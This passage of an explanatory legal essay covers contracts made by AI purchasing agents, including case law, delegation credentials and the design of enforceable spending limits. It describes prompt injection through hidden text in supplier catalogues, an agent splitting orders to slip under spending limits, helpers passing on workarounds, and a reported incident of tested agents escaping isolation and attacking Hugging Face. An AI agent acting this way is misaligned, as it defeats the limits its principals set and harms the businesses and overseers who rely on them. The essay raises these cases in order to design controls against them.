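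Even when a message is attributed to someone, its legal effect under section 9 depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. Suppose hidden text in a supplier's catalogue causes a retailer's AI agent to order chairs the retailer did not want. The order came from the retailer's software through the retailer's account, so the supplier can probably attribute it to the retailer. The retailer would then have to rely on the law of fraud or mistake. It would have a strong case if the supplier planted the text, and a weaker one if a stranger did and the supplier shipped the chairs in good faith.

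### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can adopt. In July 2024 it approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which expressly covers systems that do not always respond to the same input in the same way. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators.

Like UETA, the model law prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because no human reviewed it, but it goes further on attribution. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result is not by itself a reason to attribute it to someone else. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three factors point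 to the retailer, even if another company hosts the software.

Article 8 deals with unexpected output, and countries may leave it out. It stops a party from relying on an automated action when two conditions hold:

- the user of the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

The rule covers programming errors, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and software that works as designed but still produces something surprising. But a retailer that could never have foreseen a bizarre order is still bound by it if the supplier had no reason to find it bizarre. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output, and article 8 only softens that principle. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some participants thought existing law was sufficient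 and feared that a special rule would interfere with it.

The model law has had little direct effect so far. UNCITRAL's status table of 1 September 2026 has columns for eleven model laws, but none for this one (UNCITRAL, 2026). The six enactments listed for 2025 in UNCITRAL's annual report all concern other texts (UNCITRAL, 2026). By comparison, Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce.

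Countries may adopt UNCITRAL's rules indirectly, through the model law on digital trade that the Commonwealth published in 2025, partly to spread UNCITRAL's newer texts among its members. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, that model law covers automated contracting. For now, a company that wants the protection of article 8 should write it into its contracts.

### Three accounts of why the order binds

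The first account treats the AI agent as a tool. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the American Law Institute's current Restatement of agency law, defends this view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her article and largely agrees. DeMott describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". It is not the legal agent of either, even if it can work unsupervised, because agency requires a consensual relationship between two persons and because a legal agent must be able to pay for losses it causes. On this account, the retailer is bound for much the same reason as if it had faxed the order.

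Others would apply agency law, with or without changes. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that courts should treat such software like a legal agent authorized by its user. They object that the tool account holds the user responsible for every error, even if the error was strange or obvious to the other side. Agency law would bind the user only to acts within the software's actual or apparent authority. In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), Lauren Scholz focuses on consent. She finds it unconvincing to call software a mere tool for expressing a company's intentions when the company cannot foresee the terms the software will choose. She would treat the software as a "constructive agent", an agent by legal fiction, for forming contracts.

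Supporting the use of agency law for AI agents does not require supporting legal personality for software. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) concludes that attribution through agency law achieves the practical aims of personhood proposals without granting AI systems personhood or moral standing. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), Christina Lee argues that current agency law is inadequate because parties other than the user also influence the software, but she would adapt it rather than abandon it. These proposals fit Hohfeld's scheme fairly well, since they recognise a power to bind the user without giving the software any claim of its own.

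A third possibility is that the order is the retailer's own statement. Contract law generally judges agreement by outward conduct, so the order's effect depends on how a reasonable supplier would understand it. English judges reasoned this way about machines long before AI agents. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a car park made an offer by holding out the ticket machine at the entrance as ready to take money. The owner did not need to know that a particular driver had arrived, and nobody had to ask what authority the machine had.

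The tool and own-statement accounts overlap, because a tool can send its owner's statement. But the tool account focuses on who used the software, while the own-statement account also covers how the message looked to the person who received it.

Even if software cannot be a legal agent, its provider may be one. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* argues that this depends partly on the terms of service and on how the customer sets up the software.

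### Apparent authority and imputed knowledge

DeMott rejects the idea that AI agents are legal agents, but she thinks parts of agency law could apply to them. One is apparent authority, which would protect a supplier who cannot see the retailer's instructions and so cannot tell whether the software is following them.

Mik objects that this is unnecessary because, if the AI agent is a tool, its user is already responsible. She also argues that apparent authority requires the outsider to perceive two parties, a principal and someone acting for it. A shopper who deals with a bot on Amazon probably thinks she is dealing with Amazon. The doctrine fits even less well when the software works in the background, or when two AI agents deal with each other.

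Her point about perception is convincing for a chatbot on a company's website. It has less force for the furniture retailer if the retailer has told its suppliers in writing that an AI agent will now place its orders. Those suppliers know that the purchasing system is separate from the company, and they may well wonder what the system is allowed to buy. Apparent authority is also not entirely redundant, because it can release a user as well as bind one. If a supplier could not reasonably believe that the AI agent had authority for an order, agency law would release the retailer, while a strict tool account would hold the retailer to the order unless some other rule helped.

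DeMott also considers imputed knowledge, the rule that treats a legal agent's knowledge as the principal's. Suppose a supplier emails the AI agent to warn that one model of chair can collapse under heavy loads, and the retailer keeps selling it. If the software counts as a legal agent, the law would treat the retailer as having known about the danger. DeMott sees some appeal in this, because it would simplify litigation and reduce the advantage companies gain from opaque software. But she also warns that anyone who wants AI agents to be legal agents might have to accept that a company knows every material fact its software has processed.

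Mik doubts that the rule can work for software at all, because it developed for knowledge in human brains. Information in a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is difficult to extract. That difficulty is a good reason not to charge the retailer with everything its AI agent absorbed in training, but it hardly justifies ignoring the supplier's email, which anyone can find in the inbox. Under Section 15 of UETA, a company can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it. A company can receive a warning without knowing its contents, but if it directs warnings to an inbox that only software reads, it will struggle to persuade a court that it had no reason to know.

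### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision about a company's AI software concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640. Air Canada then refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot had linked to the page of the site that gave the correct policy.

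Moffatt claimed C$880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, and that a customer had no reason to know that one page was accurate and another was not. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

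Some summaries describe the airline's argument inaccurately. Thomsons, an Australian law firm, reports that Air Canada called the chatbot merely a tool, which is nearly the opposite of the position the tribunal rejected. The tribunal's reasoning is close to the own-statement account, and Mik cites that reasoning to show that people do not see a website's bot as a separate party.

The case is a limited guide to contracts made by AI agents. Moffatt won because the airline had negligently given him false information, and the tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had agreed to a new fare. Small-claims decisions in British Columbia also do not bind other courts. Still, it would be odd for a company to be responsible for the information its software gives customers about a contract but not for a contract the software makes.

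### Quoine v B2C2

A Singapore case about trading software involved much more money. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program that one of its directors had written. When the exchange showed too few orders to calculate a sensible price, the program defaulted to offering ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each. The market price was around 0.04 bitcoin.

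On 19 April 2017, a fault at Quoine stopped its exchange from generating its usual orders. With the market almost empty, the exchange's software calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them to close their positions. The only offers it found were from B2C2, which sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the normal price would have been about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms said that completed trades were irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

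Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. Courts can also set a contract aside on grounds of fairness if the other side ought to have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. No human on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

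In 2020, a majority of the Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it did exactly what he had written it to do. The judges therefore asked what he had known or believed from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had added the extreme price to protect B2C2 in a disrupted market, and the trial judge had accepted that he was not trying to exploit other traders' errors. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine was liable for breach of contract, although it defeated a separate claim for breach of trust.

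Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance's approach would transfer more easily to AI agents, because an agent's programmer may never have thought about the kind of order the agent later placed, and may work for a different company. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a user's state of mind from the design and operation of a system, but left the question to judges.

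### A thousand chairs instead of a hundred

Suppose the furniture retailer needs 100 chairs at $45 each. The order would cost $4,500, which is within the AI agent's limit for a single order. Instead, the agent orders 1,000 chairs for $45,000, which is nine times that limit and $5,000 more than the monthly allowance. The supplier's software confirms the order immediately.

If the AI agent is legally a tool, the order binds the retailer. The spending limits were private settings on the retailer's equipment, so the retailer bears the risk of their failure. The supplier needs to prove only that the order came from the retailer's system and that the supplier accepted it. To escape the contract, the retailer has to rely on the law of mistake.

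If courts treat the AI agent like a legal agent, the retailer has an earlier defence. The software had no actual authority to place the order, so the supplier has to establish apparent authority. The retailer cannot rely on limits it did not disclose to the supplier, and Thomsons describes the same rule in Australia. But the supplier must have reasonably believed that the software had authority. A $45,000 order should raise doubts if the account has never ordered more than $5,000 of goods. The supplier's case is much better if the account once ordered $38,000 of tables and the retailer paid without complaint.

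When a person wrongly claims authority to act for someone else, the supplier can usually sue that person. The supplier cannot sue software, so if a court found that the AI agent had no authority, the supplier would bear the loss unless the provider counts as the legal agent. This is a serious drawback of the legal-agent account, and a reason for courts to be generous in deciding what suppliers could reasonably believe about an AI agent's authority.

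If the order is the retailer's own statement, the result depends on how it would look to a reasonable supplier. An order for 1,000 chairs looks normal from a national chain, but like a typing error from a single shop that orders about 100 a month. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English court refused to let a buyer take advantage of a similar slip by sellers of hare skins, who had quoted a price per pound instead of per piece. The buyer must have realised the mistake, because the parties had always discussed prices per piece and the error cut the price to about a third.

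### When the retailer can undo the mistake

NCCUSL used almost the same numbers to explain section 10 of UETA, which covers errors in electronic messages. In its example, a buyer wants 100 widgets but the seller receives an order for 1,000, and the outcome depends on what caused the error.

| What happened | The retailer's way out |
|---|---|
| The companies had agreed on a check for errors. The retailer followed it, and the supplier skipped it | The retailer can avoid the order if the check would have caught the error |
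| An employee typed 1,000 on the supplier's automated website, which gave no chance to correct it | The employee's error may be avoidable, if she reports it promptly, follows the supplier's reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and nobody has benefited from them |
| The AI agent wrote 1,000 although it had data showing a need for 100 | The general law of mistake |
| The AI agent predicted that the shop would sell 1,000 chairs, and was wrong | Probably none |

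The special protection for typing errors covers only errors that individuals make themselves. NCCUSL treats an electronic agent's error as a system error, which falls under the general law of mistake unless the companies had agreed on a checking procedure. A person who orders through an AI agent therefore has less statutory protection than someone who places the same order by hand.

American contract law sometimes lets one side undo a contract over its own mistake. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of contract law, the mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the deal and have a material effect on the exchange, and the party who made it must not have taken on the risk. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. Courts have applied these rules to help builders who made clerical errors in their bids,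 so carelessness alone need not prevent the retailer from undoing its contract. A poor forecast does not count as a mistake under these rules, because it is a business judgment about the future rather than an error about an existing fact.

The supplier will argue that the retailer took on the risk when it let software order without review. This argument is fairly strong, because the retailer chose the software and saved the cost of an employee, but it is weaker if the supplier had clear signs of an error. The outcome then depends on whether the supplier had reason to know of the error when only its software handled the order.

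The outcome depends on how the court assesses the supplier's knowledge. If it looks at the supplier's programmer, as the majority did in *Quoine*, the retailer will probably lose, because the programmer never thought about this customer. If it imputes to the supplier whatever its software had processed, the supplier is treated as knowing from the order history that 1,000 chairs was ten times the usual amount, which helps the retailer. Under Mance's approach, the court considers what a reasonable person at the supplier would have concluded from the order, which also helps the retailer. This approach seems the fairest of the three, because a supplier should not improve its legal position by removing the employee who would have noticed the mistake.

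Whichever rule applies, the retailer should tell the supplier as soon as it finds the error, say that it did not intend the order, and leave the chairs in their boxes. If it starts selling them, a court may find that it has accepted the deal. Stern and Greenwood make a similar point about ratification, the rule that a principal who approves an unauthorised act afterwards becomes bound by it.

If the order does bind the retailer, it may owe less than the full price for chairs it refuses. Suppose it keeps 100 and rejects the other 900, and the supplier resells those for $40 each. The supplier has lost $5 a chair, or $4,500, plus the costs of storage and resale. It could claim more if it can show that it would have made the second sale even if the retailer had kept all the chairs.

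### Agreeing the rules beforehand

The retailer can avoid most of these arguments by adding a short clause to its supply agreements that requires a named employee to confirm any order above $5,000 before it takes effect. The supplier would then know about the limit and could no longer claim that it reasonably believed the AI agent could spend $45,000 alone. The confirmation requirement may also count as an agreed check for errors under section 10 of UETA, because the Act's definition of a security procedure includes callbacks and other acknowledgements. A supplier that ships 1,000 chairs without getting confirmation would have great difficulty holding the retailer to the order.

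*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard clauses for this purpose, written for the European Law Institute, which develops proposals for European law. The May 2026 text is a working draft that the Institute has not yet approved. Companies can already follow the basic idea in article 7 of the UNCITRAL model law, which puts the parties' own procedure for attributing automated actions first and applies the statutory rule only if they have none.

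Two companies may also disagree about which terms their AI agents agreed to. Each company usually has its own standard terms on matters such as late delivery and returns, and the agents may exchange several versions while negotiating. The American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that handles disputes outside the courts, offers its Legal Context Protocol as a way to establish which terms the parties agreed to. This would help if the retailer and the supplier disputed the returns policy, but it would not correct the extra zero, because an accurate record of the deal would show an order for 1,000 chairs.

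If the ordering system had enforced a limit, it would have blocked the order. Desai and Riedl consider such technical controls arguably stronger than the legal means of disciplining a human agent.

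## Writing limits that people and machines can check

An ordering system can block a $45,000 order only if someone has turned "buy stock for us" into names, sums and dates that software can compare with the order. People must also be able to read the limits, because a supplier needs to know how far it can rely on the AI agent and a court may later have to decide what the retailer permitted.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

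The instruction "Buy stock for us" leaves open how many weeks of stock the shop should hold and whether a bulk discount justifies renting more storage. Adding detail helps, but nobody can foresee every choice. In Desai and Riedl's example, a self-driving car looking for the most efficient route must weigh speed against distance and tolls, and if safety were its only goal, it could stay in the garage. They also cite a scenario in which an AI agent that has to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys a ticket to Japan.

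Agency law fills such gaps with implied authority, which probably allowed the assistant with the urgent document to choose an expensive courier. In *Castillo v. Case Farms* (1999), for example, a federal court in Texas found that authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport. Specific instructions leave a legal agent little implied authority, while a principal who grants wide discretion is bound by any reasonable use of it, even one he regrets. If courts treat AI agents like legal agents, a retailer that writes only "buy stock" therefore gives its agent more power than one that writes a page of conditions.

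Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with value alignment, which means training an AI system to act in line with human values when its instructions run out. Developers first train a language model on examples of preferred responses. They then have people or another model rate its outputs, and use the ratings to make highly rated responses more likely. Most developers aim for a system that is helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai expect this training to make AI agents better at working out what a user left unsaid, but they accept that the right answer can change with circumstances. One shopping bot spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. An agent can reasonably infer from a grocery list that the user wants the best price, but that doesn't settle whether to pay far more for eggs during a bird flu outbreak or go without them.

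The comparison is only partly right. Implied authority depends on what one principal said and what a person in the agent's place could reasonably take it to mean, and a human agent who gets it wrong may have to pay. Alignment training usually happens before the retailer buys the software, and it shapes how the software responds for everyone who buys it. It may stop the AI agent from defrauding a supplier, but it doesn't teach the agent how many chairs this shop sells.

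Desai and Riedl rely heavily on a different kind of limit, which comes from application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats through which one program makes requests of another. A language model by itself only produces text, so to buy something, the software around it must send the seller's API a product number, a delivery address and payment details in the right form, and the seller's system can refuse. In one of their examples, a historian asks an AI agent for references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a book that competing pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million and tries to buy it, but her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

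This works well against absurd sums. It would do less for the furniture retailer, because a credit limit reflects what a buyer can pay rather than what it has authorised, and the company may well be able to pay $45,000. If the supplier ships on account and sends an invoice later, no card company sees the order at all. The retailer needs its own ordering system to check every order, and the AI agent must be unable to bypass it. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its user's computer, can execute any command the user could. Such an agent could open the supplier's website, log in with a saved password and place an order outside the retailer's system.

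### Credentials for the user, the AI agent and the delegation

Another weakness of limits inside the retailer's system is that the supplier can't see them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show limits to outsiders, so that a website or another company could confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the act.

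Their proposal builds on two systems that most internet users have already met. OAuth 2.0 lets someone give one online service limited access to another. A traveller can allow a calendar service to read her itinerary from an airline, for example, and the access continues while she is offline. OpenID Connect adds proof of identity. A company such as Google, acting as the "OpenID provider", checks who the user is and issues an ID token, a signed digital record that other services can verify. South and colleagues keep this token and add two more, one for the AI agent and one for the delegation. In the retailer's case, the process would work like this:

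1. The purchasing manager logs in to the OpenID provider, which issues her ID token.
2. She registers the AI agent with the provider. It receives an agent-ID token, which contains a unique identifier and can also describe what the software can and cannot do.
3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and sets out the AI agent's permissions, when they expire and where a supplier can check whether she has withdrawn them.
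4. The AI agent presents the tokens with its order, and the supplier's system verifies them before accepting.

The signed result is a delegation credential, a digital record of who authorised which AI agent to do what, and until when. South and colleagues give an example of why the description of the agent's abilities matters. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent had used a delegation credential that described this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

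South and colleagues argue that credentials would reduce the need for apparent authority, because a supplier could check what the AI agent may do instead of judging by appearances. They are right about the agent's limits, but the credential cannot prove that the manager had the power to set them. If the company lets her spend only $3,000 at a time and she signs a credential for $5,000, the supplier must again ask what it could reasonably believe about her authority.

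OpenID Connect also has practical drawbacks. Someone who uses many services may have to authorise the AI agent separately at each one, and the OpenID provider can track where the agent does business. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, the Verifiable Credentials standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which lets the holder reveal only the facts that a particular dealing requires. The retailer could then show a supplier the limit for each order without revealing its monthly budget. But developers would have to do more work to support renewal and withdrawal at scale, which OpenID Connect already handles well.

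### From plain language to access rules

A credential's usefulness depends on the permissions written into it. South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an AI agent may perform from the resources it may use, such as files, accounts and websites. Resources are easier to control. A company can list its supplier accounts and have ordinary software reject orders to any other account, but there is no such list for a task like "keep the shop well stocked".

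Plain language can express both kinds of limit, and anyone can write it. But a language model may interpret words like "sensitive data" differently in different contexts, so South and colleagues consider plain language too unreliable to use alone. They recommend combining it with formal rules. In their example, a user writes that an AI agent may read and edit the folders for a project called "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. A language model turns this into rules that name the permitted folders and exclude one called "financials2023". The user reviews the rules and corrects them if necessary. Conventional software then enforces them, so the agent can't open the excluded folder even if someone tricks it into trying.

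The translation is the weak point. South and colleagues leave the reliability of language models at this task to future work, and warn that users may miss subtle errors, especially in long sets of rules. For instance, "no more than $5,000 an order" could become a rule that ignores delivery charges. A purchasing manager is unlikely to spot this by reading code, and would do better to run sample orders through the rules and see which pass.

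The manager can also have the system ask for her approval on some decisions. South and colleagues suggest reserving this for rare or sensitive cases, because people who see too many requests start approving them without looking.

### The retailer's delegation in full

The following document puts these ideas into practice. The middle column is for people, and the right-hand column shows what conventional software can check.

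| Term | What the retailer writes | What the ordering system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The purchasing manager authorises this AI agent to order stock for the company, and she supervises it | Her signature and the AI agent's identifier |
| Purpose | Replace furniture that the shop expects to sell within eight weeks | The product is on the stock list, and the quantity plus stock on hand and on order does not exceed the last eight weeks' sales |
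| Permitted acts | Place orders on the agreed supply terms and arrange delivery to the company's warehouse | Order form and delivery address |
| Suppliers | Only those on the attached list | Supplier's account number |
| Sums | Up to $5,000 an order and $40,000 in any 30 days, including delivery and tax | Order total and running total |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027 | Date of the order |
| Forbidden acts | Add a supplier, accept new terms, borrow money, change payment details, alter these limits, or pass the task to another AI agent | The AI agent's account has no permission to do these things |
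| Cases for the purchasing manager | Any order over a limit; orders to one supplier that together exceed $5,000 in seven days; a price more than 10% above the last one paid; anything this document does not cover | The system holds the order until she approves it |

The document covers only ordering, and paying the supplier needs a separate permission, such as a payment mandate. The $40,000 limit applies to any 30-day period because a limit for each calendar month would let the AI agent commit $40,000 on 31 January and another $40,000 the next day. The end date makes the power lapse even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

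The last item in the table narrows the AI agent's implied authority. If the warehouse is full, for example, the agent has to ask before renting a storage unit. Without this item, someone could argue that permission to order stock includes permission to rent one.

Some of the forbidden acts are harder to block than they appear in the table. An AI agent that can email a supplier can agree to new terms even if it lacks permission to change them in the ordering system. The retailer should therefore tell its suppliers that only the purchasing manager can change the terms. It should also give them the $5,000 limit and the end date, either in the supply agreement or in a delegation credential, so that they can check orders against both. The retailer must enforce the 30-day total itself, because a supplier doesn't see what the AI agent orders elsewhere.

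### Four orders

Suppose the shop has sold 185 chairs in the last eight weeks and has 40 left, with none on order. The AI agent tries to buy 100 more from an approved supplier for $45 each, delivery included. The order totals $4,500 and would bring the stock to 140 chairs, so it goes out without anyone reading it.

Next, the AI agent orders $3,000 worth of tables from a supplier that received another $3,000 order that morning. Neither order exceeds $5,000, but together they come to $6,000 within seven days. The system holds the second order for the manager to review. She may well approve it, as there could be a good reason to order twice.

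The third order is for $1,900 worth of desks from a company that isn't on the list and charges 20% less than the usual supplier. The system rejects it. This may cost the retailer some money, but a new supplier with very low prices could be fraudulent, and the software can't reliably tell. It can report the offer to the manager, who decides whether to add the company to the list.

The fourth is the order for 1,000 chairs at a total of $45,000. It exceeds the limits for a single order and for any 30-day period, and it would leave the shop with far more chairs than it sells in eight weeks. The system holds the order, so the supplier never receives an offer it could accept. If the order reached the supplier some other way, the retailer would still be in a much better position than with private limits, because the supplier would have known about the $5,000 limit.

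### How limits fail

Vague purposes cause trouble even when the sums are exact. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York", which could lead to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The retailer's purpose is more precise, but its formula assumes that the next eight weeks will resemble the last eight, so orders would be too small before a holiday sale and too large after one. South and colleagues call a similar problem "contextual drift", in which instructions stay the same while circumstances change. The manager should review the formula whenever the business changes, for example when the company opens a second shop.

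Instructions planted in web pages are more dangerous because someone intends the harm. Limits cannot stop the AI agent from following hidden text in a supplier's catalogue, but they cap the loss on each unreviewed order at $5,000. If every order goes through the ordering system, the text could not get the agent to pay a stranger or order from an unknown company. South and colleagues point out that planted text could also lead a language model to write overly generous permissions when it translates plain language into rules. The retailer should write its rules in a separate session, away from supplier emails and catalogues, and the AI agent should not be able to edit them.

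Some attempts to influence an AI agent are legitimate. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to tailor their product pages to software, much as they now tailor them to people, and thinks it may be hard to separate legitimate advertising from improper interference. It is fine for a seller to emphasise durability in a product description to appeal to AI agents, but not to hide a line telling them to ignore their spending limits.

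An AI agent can get around a limit by splitting an order, even without outside interference. Desai and Riedl describe a chess program that can act beyond the board and distracts its opponent to win, pursuing its assigned goal through methods its programmer didn't want. An agent that has decided on 1,000 chairs and meets a $5,000 limit could similarly place ten orders for 100 chairs. If the retailer had only its two original limits, eight of these orders would go through, for a total of $36,000, and the ninth would fail because it would bring the total to $40,500. The retailer would own 800 chairs it didn't need. Under the fuller delegation, the system would hold the second order because it breaks both the seven-day rule and the stock rule.

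The running total has to be reliable too. If two copies of the AI agent place orders at the same moment, each may see a total that doesn't include the other's order, and both orders may pass. The system can prevent this by reserving the money before it sends an order. A purchase split over several weeks is harder to catch automatically. The AI agent could order $5,000 of goods from the same supplier every week without triggering the seven-day rule, so the manager should also check each supplier's monthly total.

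### Passing the task to other AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in groups, where one may hand part of its task to another. The retailer forbids this, but some companies will want to allow it. South and colleagues describe how the original limits could still apply after the handoff. For example, a project-management AI agent that needs financial data from an accounting AI agent forwards the user's request with a description of what the user has authorised. The accounting AI agent replies in a fixed format with its interpretation of that authorisation, such as read-only access to two columns of one set of transactions. The user or the first AI agent approves this, and the system keeps a record.

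This procedure checks what each AI agent may do, but a spending limit also needs a shared total. If the retailer's AI agent copied its permission to three helpers, and each counted only its own spending against the $40,000 limit, together they could spend $120,000 in 30 days. A company that allows onward delegation should make all helpers share one limit and give each one narrower permissions than the AI agent that appointed it. It is also safer for the user to approve the limits, because an AI agent that has misunderstood them will approve the wrong ones.

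Even with a shared total, helpers can pass on ways around the other rules. If one helper discovers that splitting an order gets it past a check, others that can see its work may do the same. The checks should therefore run in conventional software that the AI agents cannot alter, and helpers should see as little of each other's work as the task allows.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine, citing the evaluation group METR, reports that more than 1,200 agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 carried out the attack. These were advanced models under test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary purchasing system would misbehave. But it is a reason to restrict which other systems an AI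 agent can contact, as well as what it can buy.

### When the website refuses

A user who lets an AI agent act for her can't give it permission to use someone else's website. The main American case on this is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon objected that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and that its use broke the site's terms.

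On 9 March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's systems. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had continued without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Permission from Amazon's customers made no difference. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

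On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The federal statute applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user did the accessing, with the assistant as her tool. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that their reasoning depended on how the software works. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

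The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, so the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win. They left open whether a provider could be liable for an AI agent that has more autonomy or that contacts a website from the provider's servers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). They did not decide whether Amazon could sue for breach of its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

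Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September, it began blocking Meta's Muse, and customers who sent Muse to the site saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Relying on contract law is awkward for customers, who may themselves be breaking Amazon's terms if, as the Ninth Circuit held, the user is the one who accesses the site.

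Delegation credentials would meet some of Amazon's objections. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. A credential would identify the AI agent and let it act without the customer's password. But Amazon also objects that AI agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Credentials will not fix that, so a website may still turn away an AI agent it can verify.

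A bill in the US Senate would take away much of that choice. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would give users a "right of delegation", which would require covered platforms to admit a user's chosen AI agent on the same terms as the user. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the main conditions include registration of providers with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Providers would also have duties that users could not waive, such as following instructions, avoiding self-dealing and keeping auditable records. Platforms could still require security measures and exclude an AI agent in appropriate cases, but they would have to report refusals to the Commission.

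The bill envisages a separate means of access for AI agents and does not deal with software like Comet that controls the user's own browser. It also leaves open when an AI agent's act legally binds its user, and who bears the loss if an agent with valid credentials exceeds its instructions. A user could therefore gain a right to send an AI agent to a shop without any new protection against unwanted purchases.

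The bill focuses on consumers, so the furniture retailer should not count on it. Before adding a supplier to its list, the retailer should get the supplier's written agreement to accept orders from an AI agent through a specified system. If the supplier sells only through a website whose terms forbid AI agents, an employee should place those orders.

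## Letting an AI agent hold and spend money

Once a supplier confirms an order for chairs, the furniture retailer has a bill to pay. Its AI agent can pay the bill only if someone gives it access to money, but that access does not make the agent the money's owner.

If a retailer sets aside $40,000 for its AI agent, the retailer's creditors can still pursue that money, and the retailer bears the loss if the agent wastes it. The retailer can choose where to keep the money, which affects how much the agent can lose and how quickly someone can stop a payment.

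### Four ways to hold the money

The table compares four arrangements under American law, assuming ordinary contract terms.

| Arrangement | Who owns the funds | Who can freeze them | If the retailer becomes insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company credit card | The bank pays the supplier, and the retailer owes the bank | The retailer or the bank | The bank usually cancels the card and claims its debt alongside other creditors |
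| Capped sub-account | The retailer | The retailer, the bank, or a court at a creditor's request | The balance goes towards the retailer's debts |
| Escrow | Usually the retailer, until the supplier meets the agreed conditions | The escrow holder or a court | The supplier can usually still collect if it meets the conditions; if not, the money goes to the creditors |
| Crypto wallet with keys that the software controls | The retailer | Sometimes the currency's issuer; often nobody | The creditors are entitled to the balance, but someone must obtain the keys |

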